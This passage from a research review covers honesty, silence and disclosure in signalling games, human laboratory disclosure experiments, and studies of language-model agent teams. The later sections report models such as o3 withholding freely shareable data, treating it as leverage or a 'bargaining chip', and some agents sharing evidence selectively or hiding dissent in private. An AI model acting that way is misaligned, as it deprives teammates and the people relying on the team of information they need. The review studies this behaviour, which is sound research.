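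People are often honest even when they would gain by lying, not just when they are indifferent. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 experiments and found that people lie surprisingly little. The two main motives they identify are wanting to be honest and wanting to be seen as honest. Someone who only wants to be seen as honest has less reason to volunteer a fact if nobody knows they have it.

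A sender may also dislike lying without wanting to tell the truth, in which case she may prefer to stay silent. *Enjoy the Silence* (Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, 2009) separated these two motives in an experiment with 240 students. The receiver chose between two options, one that gave the receiver 5 and the sender 1, and another that did the reverse. The sender knew which was which, and could tell the truth, lie, or pay a small fee to stay silent. A selfish sender would never pay the fee, because she could do just as well by sending an uninformative message.

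Senders nevertheless paid to stay silent about 10% of the time, whether the fee was 0.1 or 0.5. The messages they did send were true 52% of the time at the lower fee and 54% at the higher one, and only the 54% was significantly above half. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz conclude that both motives were present, with the aversion to lying slightly stronger. *Deceptive Communication* similarly found that senders preferred to deceive by evading the truth rather than by lying directly, especially if they could tell part of the truth.

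Agent_5 could therefore refuse to send false figures and still send nothing. An agent's preference for honesty predicts disclosure only if the agent prefers telling the truth to staying silent.

### Rivalry and concern for the receiver

A sender who dislikes earning less than the receiver has a reason to withhold information even when sharing it costs nothing. *Strategic information transmission and social preferences* (Cabrales, Feri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 204 participants. In each round, the computer assigned a colour, black or white, to each of the sender, the receiver and an object. A player had an interest in the object only if its colour matched their own. The sender knew all three colours and told the receiver, truthfully or not, what colour the object was. The receiver then chose how much to bid.

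A sender with no interest in the object earned 20 whatever the receiver did. The receiver, if interested, earned 160 by bidding high and 50 by bidding low. With selfish players, the game has an equilibrium in which uninterested senders always tell the truth, another in which they tell the truth only if the receiver's colour differs from their own, and a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information.

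A sender who earns the same amount either way may still prefer to lie or tell the truth because of envy and an aversion to lying. Suppose the sender's utility falls by α for every unit by which the receiver is ahead, and by L if the sender lies. If the receiver is interested and believes the message, the receiver ends up 140 units ahead when the sender tells the truth and 30 ahead when the sender lies. The sender lies if 110α is greater than L. Even if α is only 0.1, a sender with L below 11 would deceive the receiver for no gain in money.

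About a third of the messages from uninterested senders were false. Some were probably mistakes, since 17% of messages were false even when the sender was interested and the receiver wasn't, and a believed lie could only hurt the sender. The gap between the two rates suggests envy played a part. The experiment shows that people will mislead others for no material gain, but it doesn't measure how often they would stay silent, because senders had to name a colour.

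In the simulated company, an agent motivated only by rivalry would have more reason to give a false figure than to stay silent, because if agent_4 submits a task with a false value, agent_4 is penalised and agent_5 is not. Silence would make more sense for an agent that wants to stay ahead but is reluctant to lie.

Concern for the receiver usually favours disclosure, but Barton found an exception. In his model the sender's main payoff depends on what the receiver does but not on the facts, as with a salesperson who earns the same commission whichever product suits the customer. Some messages can leave such a sender equally well off, so he may be willing to choose between them based on the facts. But if he slightly prefers one message for personal reasons unrelated to the facts, he will follow that preference instead, and the messages generally stop being informative.

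A little empathy can restore communication, but it can also prevent communication. In Barton's example of a salesperson with products of different quality, persuading the customer requires some risk that she makes a costly mistake. An empathetic salesperson won't lead her into that mistake, so only babbling remains, even though it is worse for the pair. This complication doesn't apply to agent_5, because sending agent_4 the true figure can only help agent_4.

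### A shared goal and team reasoning

If every agent's payoff is the total revenue, agent_5 should send the figure, because sending is at least as good as silence whatever agent_4 does.

Sharing is harder when agents must coordinate on how to do it. Suppose two agents can exchange data through a shared table or by direct messages, and they have to choose without consulting each other. Each gets 2 if both use the table and 1 if both use messages. If they choose differently, no data arrives and both get 0. Game theorists call this *Hi-Lo*.

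Standard game theory can't justify using the table, even though it seems obviously right. An agent should use the table only if it expects the other to, and the other's choice depends on the same expectation. It is also an equilibrium for both to use messages. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) points out that making the agents care about each other doesn't help. The two payoffs are already equal in every outcome, so replacing each with a weighted average of the two leaves the game unchanged.

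The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden separately developed a solution called *team reasoning*. A team reasoner asks what "we" want and what her part in it is, whereas a player ordinarily asks what she should do to get what she wants, given what she expects from others. Two agents who reason as a team each use the table, because the best combination for them is for both to use it. In experiments, almost everyone makes the equivalent choice.

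According to Gold's survey *Team Reasoning*, Bacharach and Sugden disagree about whether a person keeps acting for the group when others don't cooperate. For Bacharach, thinking of a group as "us" is a psychological process, and someone who does so pursues the group's interests even if some members don't. Sugden requires assurance, so in *The logic of team reasoning* (2003) a person acts as a member of the team only if she has reason to believe that the others have accepted the same principle. If agent_4 had ignored agent_5's earlier requests, Bacharach's team reasoner would still send the Region 5 figure, while Sugden's might stop.

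Bacharach and Sugden also differ over the team's goal. Bacharach's team can maximise the total or average payoff, even at a member's expense. In Sugden's later work, every member must benefit, so a single transfer that does nothing for agent_5 wouldn't qualify. A general practice of sharing could, because over twenty rounds every agent needs data from others. The company's instruction is closer to Bacharach's version, since the goal it sets is the highest total and it doesn't require each agent to gain.

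Researchers still dispute whether changing the payoffs is enough to produce team reasoning. Duijf argues that team reasoning amounts to a particular change in payoffs. Colman (2022), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, replies that such a change imitates the resulting choices but leaves out the switch from "I" to "we". The dispute matters little for the Region 5 figure, which an agent should share under either approach. In a game like Hi-Lo, though, an AI agent could pursue the group's total and still choose the worse channel because it expects the others to.

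Talking beforehand may help if the agents have a slight preference for honesty. Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, Meaning and Games*, study players who announce what they will do and prefer to be honest when honesty doesn't lower their payoff. In the paper's coordination games, only the best outcome is stable when a large population plays repeatedly and more successful strategies spread. Heller (2014), in *Language, meaning, and games*, shows that this result depends on a sharp cutoff in the players' preferences, under which honesty counts only when no payoff is at stake. Small penalties for lying don't produce the result by themselves.

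### Benchmarks for judging an AI sender

The table gives the prediction for each case, assuming the sender understands the rules and can carry out its choice. A sender can move between cases during a game, as the traders studied by Galanis do when they reach their last turn.

| Incentive case | Predicted behaviour | What would count as a departure |
|---|---|---|
| The sender can prove its claims, wants to look good and faces a skeptical receiver who responds to small differences | Every sender above the lowest level discloses | Silence from a sender above the lowest level |
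| The sender can't prove its claims, and its interests partly conflict with the receiver's | Vague reports, with at most three categories when b = 1/20, or babbling | Reports that distinguish more levels than the bias allows; vagueness and silence are not departures |
| The sender's payoff is the same whatever it does | Self-interest gives no prediction; a taste for telling the truth gives disclosure, and rivalry gives silence or lies | Nothing, unless the observer specifies a tie-breaking rule or the sender has instructions to share |
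| The sender and receiver share a goal, and the information is useful to it | Prompt, complete and truthful sharing | Withholding, harmful delay or a false report |
| Disclosure lowers the sender's payoff, through a fee or through what others do with the information | Silence, unless disclosure also brings a gain that exceeds the loss | Disclosure at a net loss, or silence when disclosing would bring a net gain |

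## Laboratory evidence on people in disclosure games

When people can prove what they know and want to look good, they nearly always disclose good news but often withhold bad news, including news they should disclose according to the unraveling argument. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory disclosure games with five quality levels.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, designed the disclosure game that several later experiments copy. At a Harvard laboratory, 324 people played 45 rounds in anonymous, changing pairs. In each round a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to the sender, who could report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number to the nearest half. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the number, and senders earned more the higher the guess.

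The table shows results for two groups. People in the no-feedback group kept the same role, sender or receiver, throughout and were told nothing after each round. People in the feedback group switched roles at random and, after each round, saw the true number, the sender's choice, the guess and their own earnings.

| | Theory | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders with a 1 who disclosed | Any share | 11% | 11% |
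| Senders with a 2 who disclosed | 100% | 42% | 50% |
| Senders with a 3 who disclosed | 100% | 82% | 85% |
| Senders with a 4 who disclosed | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Senders with a 5 who disclosed | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Average number hidden | 1 | 1.73 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 1 | 2.24 | 1.90 |

Jin and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to the receivers. Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high after silence. Senders in the no-feedback group, asked at the end, estimated the average guess after silence at 2.27, which was almost exactly right. A sender who expects that guess has little reason to report a 2. In every group, more than 85% of senders' decisions were consistent with their stated expectations.

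Receivers were less accurate about senders. Those without feedback thought that about 27% of senders with a 2 had disclosed it, when 42% had. They therefore overestimated how often silent senders had a 2. Paying ten times as much in an extra task barely changed receivers' losses, which were about 9% of what the best guess would have earned, while senders' losses fell from about 5% to 3%.

### Receivers who neglect what silence implies

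Economists often describe this error with *cursed equilibrium*, a concept that Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin introduced in 2005. A "cursed" player knows how often others take each action but underestimates how much their actions depend on what they know. In the disclosure game, such a receiver knows that senders are often silent but partly overlooks that the silent ones tend to have low numbers. If χ measures the degree of neglect, from 0 to 1, then

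estimate after silence = χ × 3 + (1 − χ) × true average of the hidden numbers

The 3 is the average of all five numbers.

In the example with a seller, a buyer and five quality levels, the formula gives the values of χ at which a seller should stay silent. Suppose sellers with a 1 or a 2 say nothing, so the true average behind silence is 1.5. The buyer then pays 1.5 + 1.5χ. This is more than 2 when χ exceeds one third, so the seller with a 2 does better by staying silent. If only the seller with a 1 were silent, the buyer would pay 1 + 2χ, and the seller with a 2 would gain from silence only if χ exceeded one half. When χ is between one third and one half, either pattern can be an equilibrium.

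A seller with a 3 has no reason to stay silent unless the buyer is more extreme. If he and the two types below him all stay silent, the buyer pays 2 + χ, which reaches 3 only when χ is 1. Silence is then also a best reply for him, but only because he gets 3 whether or not he discloses.

In the laboratory game, a sender earned −29 points if the receiver guessed 1, 17 if the guess was 2, and 57 if it was 3. A sender with a 2 therefore earned 17 by reporting it. Hiding it earned 57 from a naive receiver, who ignored the meaning of silence and guessed 3, and −29 from a fully skeptical one, who guessed 1. Hiding a 2 therefore earned more on average than reporting it if at least 54% of receivers were naive. A sender with a 3 was sure to earn 57 by reporting it and risked earning 86 points less by hiding it.

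Jin and colleagues estimated χ for each person and found most people near one extreme or the other, so senders did face a mixture of this kind. For the no-feedback group as a whole, they could only place χ between 0.04 and 0.59 because guesses came in half-point steps. Some receivers guessed too high even when the number was on the screen, so the estimate allows for confusion and generosity, but these explained little of the error in receivers' guesses when senders stayed silent.

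Feedback largely corrected receivers' tendency to guess too high when senders stayed silent. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who had feedback guessed 1.50 on average after silence, when the hidden numbers averaged 1.46. Those without feedback still guessed 2.18, when the hidden numbers averaged 1.59. Switching roles can't account for the improvement, because a third group switched roles without feedback and still guessed about 0.4 too high at the end. After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed people how often senders in their session had disclosed each number, but guesses over the next five rounds did not change significantly.

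### Advice, a familiar setting and a second number

In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth tested whether receivers do better when they can discuss the problem or when it looks less abstract. The experiment had 303 participants at the University of Nottingham, who received no feedback. Each sender faced two receivers. In one version, the receivers could chat for up to a minute before guessing separately. In another, the sender played a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a food hygiene rating, and the receivers played customers.

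Neither change significantly affected disclosure or guesses. In all three versions, receivers' guesses after silence averaged between 2.19 and 2.26, while the hidden numbers averaged between 1.82 and 1.96. Only about 3% of chat messages discussed why a sender might be silent, for example by noting that he would surely reveal a 4 or 5. Pairs who exchanged more of these messages tended to guess lower, though the evidence is weak.

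Montero and Sheth partly blame senders. Given how receivers guessed, a sender did best by hiding a 1 or 2 and revealing anything higher. If all senders had done this, the hidden numbers would have averaged 1.5, but senders hid a 3 in roughly a third of cases. Given what senders actually hid, the best guess for receivers was 2, and a guess of 1.5 or 2.5 would have earned nearly as much.

After silence, people at Nottingham and people at Harvard without feedback made almost the same average guess, but the guess was less mistaken at Nottingham because senders there were hiding higher numbers. A receiver who guesses above 1 may have noticed that senders with a 2 or a 3 are often silent, so she isn't necessarily naive.

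A receiver has to imagine what the sender would have done with each possible number to interpret silence correctly. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) tried to make this conditional reasoning easier by giving senders two numbers instead of one. The sender could disclose both, either or neither. A receiver who sees a 4 next to a blank has a strong hint that the undisclosed number is worse. In the experiment, 120 University of Maryland students took part, half with one number and half with two, again without feedback.

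As Farina and Leccese had hoped, senders disclosed low numbers more often when they had two numbers than when they had one. Disclosure of a 2 rose from 29% to 51%, and disclosure of a 1 rose from 6% to 16%. Disclosure of higher numbers hardly changed. Senders expected receivers to guess 1.97 if both numbers were hidden but 1.75 if only one was.

Receivers did not become more skeptical. Their average guess about a hidden number was 2.58 in the two-number game and 2.25 in the one-number game, though the hidden numbers averaged below 2 in both. They guessed no lower when the sender had disclosed the other number. Here the remaining error lies with the receivers. Senders overestimated how skeptical receivers would be, so they disclosed more bad news than was in their own interest.

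*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), however, reports an experiment in which senders chose what to show from a larger pool of evidence and behaviour matched the theory's main qualitative predictions.

### Senders who reason only a few steps

A sender may also stay silent because he doesn't follow the unraveling argument far enough. In *level-k* models, which limit players' depth of reasoning, a level-0 player acts without thinking about others. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. The worse a sender's news, the more steps of the unraveling argument he must follow to see that disclosing it is better for him than staying silent.

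Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning*, tested this account with a computer program as the employer, which rules out errors by the receiver. Six people played workers with productivities of 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200. A worker who revealed her productivity was paid that amount minus a fee. The program paid each silent worker the actual average productivity of the silent workers. Disclosure wasn't free, but the fee was low enough that in equilibrium every worker except the one with productivity 200 reveals.

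With a fee of 100, the worker with 607 gets 507 by revealing, more than the 483 she would get if everyone stayed silent. The worker with 582 would get only 482 by revealing, so she should reveal only if she expects the top worker to do so, which lowers the pay for silence to 458. Each worker further down needs one more step of reasoning, and the worker with 448 needs five. With a fee of 28, the top three gain by revealing even if nobody else does, and the next two need only two steps.

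Benndorf and colleagues also ran versions in which workers had five minutes to revise their choices while seeing everyone's current choices and the resulting pay, so they did not have to predict either. The table gives the share of the top five workers who revealed.

| Fee for revealing | Other workers' choices hidden | Other workers' choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 67% |
| 28 | 78% | 95% |

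The pattern across workers also fits the account. Disclosure fell by about 19 percentage points with each place down the ranking when the fee was high and choices were hidden, but it didn't fall when the fee was low and choices were visible.

All of the shortfall here comes from senders, but not every silent worker made a mistake. At the high fee, if the top worker stays silent, the worker with 582 is right to stay silent too, and so is everyone below her. One person's error can therefore prevent further disclosure, which may be why visible choices alone didn't produce full disclosure. The difference between 55% and 67% is not statistically significant. A lower fee shortens the reasoning, but it also increases the gain from revealing. If the other workers play the equilibrium, that gain rises from 24 to 96 for the worker with 448, so some people may simply have responded to the money.

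Limited reasoning can also explain naive receivers. Montero and Sheth point out that a receiver who thinks senders disclose at random, regardless of their number, will guess 3 when a sender stays silent. A fully cursed receiver makes the same guess, so researchers can't tell from the guess alone which explanation is right.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Companies show a similar pattern. Before the United States required nutrition labels, salad dressing makers almost always disclosed fat content when it was low, but did so only about 60% of the time when it was medium and 9% when it was high, according to data from Mathios that Montero and Sheth cite. Jin and colleagues mention that some film studios keep weaker films from critics until release, and that audiences don't fully infer that those films tend to be worse.

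Silence is harder to interpret in such markets because it can have innocent causes. In a British survey that Montero and Sheth describe, 62% of people associated a missing hygiene sticker with poor hygiene, but 17% thought that nobody had inspected the business yet and 9% thought that the owner hadn't got round to putting the sticker up. In the laboratory games, receivers know that the sender has the number and chose to hide it.

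Receivers outside the laboratory may also have other information, such as reviews. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, added a public signal about the sender's number to a laboratory game. When the signal was more favourable, senders disclosed less often and receivers guessed higher after silence. The signal could leave receivers knowing less than they would have without it, especially when it was only moderately reliable.

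### Measures that carry over to AI agents

Two measures from these experiments apply directly to AI agents that can prove their claims and want to look good:

disclosure rate at a level = disclosures by senders at that level / all senders at that level

receiver's error after silence = average guess after silence − average level hidden

AI agents need to be compared with people who played under the same conditions. If an agent's prompt never reports the results of earlier rounds, the matching human group is the one that received no feedback. An AI sender that often hides a 2 behaves much like people in that group, but one that often hides a 5 does worse than they do.

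An overall disclosure rate would miss this difference. One AI sender might always disclose a 3, 4 or 5 and never a 1 or 2, while another forgets to send its number 40% of the time, whatever the number is. If the five numbers are equally likely, both senders disclose 60% of the time, but the average undisclosed number is 1.5 for the selective sender and 3 for the forgetful one. A receiver who guesses 2.25 after silence, as people typically do, would on average be 0.75 too high with the selective sender and 0.75 too low with the forgetful one.

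## Experiments on AI teams in which sharing is free

People in disclosure games hide bad news because they expect to gain by it. The agents in Yadav and colleagues' simulated company have no such motive and are instructed to cooperate. Ten copies of one language model play for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of data, each agent starts with its own set, and a public directory lists who holds each piece. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four randomly drawn pieces. It earns $10,000 for each task it submits and then receives a new one.

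A simple program shows how much such a team could achieve. On each turn it requests every missing piece from every agent listed as holding it, sends whatever others have requested and submits any task that is ready. Data requested in one round arrives in time for submission in the next, so each agent can finish two tasks every two rounds, which comes to 200 tasks for the whole team. The program averaged 204 because pieces spread over time, so agents more often already hold what a new task needs.

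Yadav and colleagues ran eight models from 2025 five times each. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed an average of 161 tasks, or 78.9% of the ceiling. OpenAI's o3 completed 34 (16.9%), while the weaker o3-mini completed 103 (50.4%). General ability did not predict output across the eight models (correlation 0.16), but a sample this small could reveal only a very strong relationship.

### Failing to share, ask or submit

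A team can do badly because its agents don't send data, don't ask for it or don't submit finished tasks. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues ran two more versions of the game. In one, the program makes all the requests, and the agents decide whether to answer them. In the other, the program answers every request truthfully, so the agents only have to ask and submit.

| Model | Output, normal game | Requests answered truthfully, normal game | Output when the program asks | Output when the program answers |
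|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 94.6% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 45.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 65.9% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 77.0% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

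Output is a share of the maximum of 204 tasks. The share of requests answered can exceed 100% because it also counts data that agents send without being asked.

Gemini 2.5 Flash does well when the program asks for data but badly when the model has to ask, so its weakness is in asking or submitting. o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini show the opposite pattern, exceeding 90% of the ceiling when the program answers but staying below 20% when it asks. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models understand the game and actively withhold data.

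That conclusion is too strong for the evidence in the table. Agents still have to submit their own tasks when the program does the asking, and o3 then submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it held all the data, while o3-mini submitted 61%. Both submitted 100% when the program did the answering. Some of their lost output therefore came from failing to submit. Automating the answers also relieves each agent of the work of answering, so it would help an agent that is willing to share but copes badly with several duties at once.

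### The case of o3-mini

o3-mini fits the diagnosis worst. It answered 94.6% of requests in the normal game and reached half the ceiling. When the program took over the asking, its output fell by two thirds. An agent that didn't want to share would have no obvious reason to do so much worse once someone else handled its requests.

It also kept answering most of them (76.5%). If each request had an independent 76.5% chance of an answer, each missing piece had one holder, and the program repeated unanswered requests every round, the four pieces for a task would take about 1.9 rounds to arrive on average, instead of 1. Adding a round for submission gives 2.9 rounds per task instead of 2, which would put output at roughly 68% of the ceiling. Multiplying by the 61% of ready tasks that o3-mini submitted still leaves 41%, far above the actual 17.2%. Agents may have repeatedly refused to send the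 same pieces, or unrequested data may have inflated the response rate.

One possible explanation is overload, since the program sends requests to every listed holder in every round and o3-mini may have lost track of which requests mattered. But Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash faced the same stream of requests and improved, so overload would have to affect some models much more than others. Increasing the team size alone, from 10 agents to 20, lowered o3-mini's output only from 50% to 47% of the ceiling.

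Yadav and colleagues report that doubling the team from ten agents to 20 sharply reduced the share of ready tasks submitted, from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. But their 20-agent figures equal completed tasks divided by 400, the theoretical maximum for a team of that size. Those figures measure output, so the drop doesn't show that agents became worse at submitting ready tasks.

### Why an unanswered request may be harmless

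A team can work well with a response rate below 100%. If agent_4 asks both agent_2 and agent_5 for the Region 5 figure and agent_2 sends it, agent_5 doesn't need to reply. Even the perfect program had a response rate of only 85% with 20 agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 100% of requests in 10-round games and 87% in 30-round games, but its output was higher in the longer games, at 83% of the ceiling compared with 77%.

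The paper also reports two different response rates for each of two models in the normal 20-round game. The rate for o3-mini is 70.5% in an appendix and 94.6% elsewhere, and the rate for GPT-4.1-mini is 15.8% in the appendix and 77.0% elsewhere. Both models' output figures are the same in both places, so the difference probably comes from how the paper counts requests or answers.

Agents can also send false values, which halve what the receiver earns from the task. The printed example of agent_4's view contains signs of this. Agent_4 has received two values for the same quarter's sales, 71 from agent_5 and 66 from agent_1, and agent_6 has warned everyone about "degraded information". But Yadav and colleagues don't report separate counts of late or altered data. Their response rate includes only truthful answers, so if it is 60%, the other 40% could be any mix of silence, late answers and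 lies.

### What the agents wrote in private

Stronger evidence of deliberate withholding comes from the agents' private notes. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding data, using it as leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They left out phrases such as "wait for", which an agent might use when it is simply waiting for a reply to a request.

Such language appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One of o3's notes described some data as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about answering others' requests first to build goodwill. Trading terms appeared 27 times per 1,000 words in o3's notes and about once per 1,000 in Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although the game has no market.

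These results support the diagnosis for o3 but weaken it for o3-mini, which used explicit withholding language in only 0.1% of its notes. In the games whose notes Yadav and colleagues searched, o3-mini completed 27 tasks per run, compared with 103 in the baseline. The notes may therefore come from different games than the baseline results, in which case the two sets of figures don't describe the same behaviour.

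Even o3's notes could reflect a mistaken belief that sending a piece of data meant losing it. The prompt tells agents to use a command "to transfer" data and never states that the sender keeps a copy. In another note that Yadav and colleagues quote as an example of withholding, o3 planned to wait for replies "so I can retain what I need", which makes sense if it believed this. An attentive agent could discover that it keeps what it sends, because sent pieces remain on its list of holdings, as agent_4's list shows. But if o3 missed this, it may have thought sharing meant giving up data, even though sharing was free under the rules.

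### A bonus, clearer instructions and less information

Yadav and colleagues then tested three changes separately. In the first, they paid the sender $1,000 for every piece it truthfully shared, a tenth of the value of a task. In the second, they left sharing unpaid but told agents the best policy, which was to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit as soon as they could. In the third, they hid the table of other agents' revenues, public system messages and each agent's record of its own private notes.

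| Model | Change in output with the bonus | Change with explicit instructions | Change with less information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +190.7% | +82.6% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | +74.5% | +99.3% | +48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +46.8% | +78.0% | +26.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +20.3% | +64.4% | +113.6% |
| o3-mini | +19.6% | +25.3% | +29.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +9.6% | +20.6% | +3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.1% | +2.4% | +0.5% |
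| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.7% | +5.9% | −15.0% |

The bonus makes sharing profitable as well as free, and o3 nearly tripled its output in response, from 34 tasks to 100. This may be because o3 cares about its own revenue and had lacked a reason to send. It could also be pursuing the company's total revenue, which the bonus raises too because nobody else pays for it. Or o3 may have taken the bonus as a sign that the company wanted agents to share.

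The gain came partly from o3 submitting more of its ready tasks. That share rose from 45% to 77%, while its response rate to requests rose from 60% to 69%. A payment for sending shouldn't directly affect submission, so perhaps o3 had been delaying its own work while it waited for trades to close, though the results don't establish that.

For seven of the eight models, explicit instructions helped more than the bonus did. GPT-5-mini doubled its output to 157 tasks with the instructions and reached 137 with the bonus. If it had been withholding information mainly because it had nothing to gain, we would expect the bonus to work better. Yadav and colleagues place GPT-5-mini among the unwilling models based on the automated versions, but when they discuss its response to the instructions, they treat it as a model that needed help with execution.

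The instructions can't establish which description is right, because they tell agents both to send and to submit. They do show that the original wording was incomplete for most models. An agent told to "cooperate with the other agents" can believe it is doing so by arranging fair exchanges. An instruction to send what others request rules out that interpretation.

Hiding information from the agents, including each other's revenues, had mixed effects. GPT-4.1-mini more than doubled its output, though only from 12 tasks to 25, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing others' revenues had encouraged some models to compete. But hiding the information also shortened the prompt and removed earlier notes, so less clutter could explain GPT-4.1-mini's improvement equally well.

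Of the eight models, o3 gives the best evidence of withholding. It did no better when the program asked on its behalf, it wrote openly about leverage, and it responded strongly to a small payment. However, it is uncertain whether o3 knew that sharing was free. The evidence on GPT-5-mini is mixed, and something other than unwillingness seems more likely to explain o3-mini's behavior.

### Facts that nobody knows to ask for

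In the simulated company, agents can look up who holds what and ask for it. In other settings, an agent often doesn't know that a colleague has a useful fact, and the colleague doesn't know that the fact is new to everyone else. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1980s with *hidden-profile* tasks. Everyone in a group receives the same facts, which favour a wrong answer, and each member also receives facts that nobody else has. Members can find the right answer only by combining their facts.

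Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the method for AI agents. In one of their tasks, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. West City lies across a bridge and East Town through a tunnel, and both have offered help. North Hill has a usable school, but a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. Each leader also has one private fact:

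- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which cars can still reach. None of the facts is very informative alone, so each leader has to mention something before its importance is clear.

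The full benchmark, *HiddenBench*, has 65 such tasks. Li and colleagues selected 57 of them from 200 candidates written by GPT-4.1, keeping those that agents usually solved with all the facts but rarely with only their own. They then tested 15 models. On average, a single agent with every fact chose correctly 80.7% of the time, but agents that had to pool the facts in discussion did so only 30.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%.

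Agents in these tasks share a goal and lose nothing by speaking, so under the game-theoretic benchmark they should disclose every useful fact. If an agent leaves out a fact, that is weaker evidence of unwillingness than if it ignored a request for it. The standard prompt doesn't mention that agents hold different facts, and an agent that assumes everyone has read the same briefing has no reason to repeat it. The prompt also asks agents to keep each message to one or two sentences.

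Li and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters by changing the prompt for GPT-4.1 on three tasks. Accuracy after discussion was 23.3% with the standard prompt, 36.7% when agents were told that they had different information, and 46.7% when they were told to share everything. The same model reached 73.3% when given all the facts. Not knowing that their information differed therefore explains part of the agents' failure, but they still fell short of 73.3% when told to share everything.

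On 18 tasks, Li and colleagues made each agent share everything it knew in its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. Agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, so the problem was getting the facts into the discussion.

A lighter change worked nearly as well for GPT-4.1. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the evidence before voting. Accuracy on the same 18 tasks rose to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents earned nothing extra for this and still didn't know that their information differed. Agents determined to keep facts to themselves probably wouldn't have improved so much, so it seems more likely that, without this change, the agents settled on an answer before anyone had a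 reason to bring up the remaining facts.

Larger groups gained less from discussion. It added 35 percentage points to accuracy in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven, though the larger groups faced different tasks. More rounds of discussion didn't reliably help either. GPT-4.1 did better with 15 rounds than with 5 or 10, but worse again with 20.

People make similar mistakes. Li and colleagues gave three of the tasks to 96 participants, some with partial information and some with all the facts. Those with partial information chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, while those with all the facts were right 60.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 did worse than people on these tasks both before and after discussion when it had partial information, but better when given all the facts. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a review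 of 25 years of such experiments on people, which found that groups spend much more time discussing facts everyone knows than facts only one member knows.

### Newer models and selective sharing

Experiments from 2026 give agents a more explicit choice about whether to share. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as members of a hiring panel. Five agents compare two candidates, and the stronger candidate is the one with more positive findings. In each of three rounds, an agent announces a recommendation and may share one of its private findings. Sharing is free, and the prompt tells agents that their private notes are theirs alone.

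The shared briefing contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. In the hardest version, each agent also has one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so it sees a count of 4 to 3 in favour of the weaker one. Three rounds are enough for everyone to post everything. If they did, the count would be 11 to 8 in favour of the stronger candidate.

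If each agent instead posts only the finding that supports its first choice, every agent sees eight findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. The panel then becomes more confident in the wrong answer, although no agent has lied or gained anything.

Models that reason at length before answering tended to post evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence for the correct one. GPT-4o-mini, an older model that doesn't reason first, shared enough evidence more often. It was worse at using that evidence, but it still gained more from discussion. The agents on the panel had no stake in either candidate, so self-interest can't explain why they shared selectively. They may have treated the discussion as a debate, in which speakers normally offer evidence for their own side.

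Mansuri and colleagues also measured a different kind of withholding, in which an agent publicly agrees with the majority although it had given another answer in private. They worked out how much of this a team can tolerate. Suppose nearly everyone is wrong, and let c be the probability that a correct agent states the majority's answer instead of its own. Having done so, it adopts that answer in private with probability a. Let γ be the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents from wrong answers to right ones. Each round then multiplies the number of correct agents by

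1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The correct minority grows only if this exceeds 1, which requires

c < γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, for example, the team can recover as long as correct agents hide their view less than 55% of the time. In the experiments, teams whose hiding rate was further above their own limit generally gained less from discussion, though the pattern was unclear on one of the four sets of tasks.

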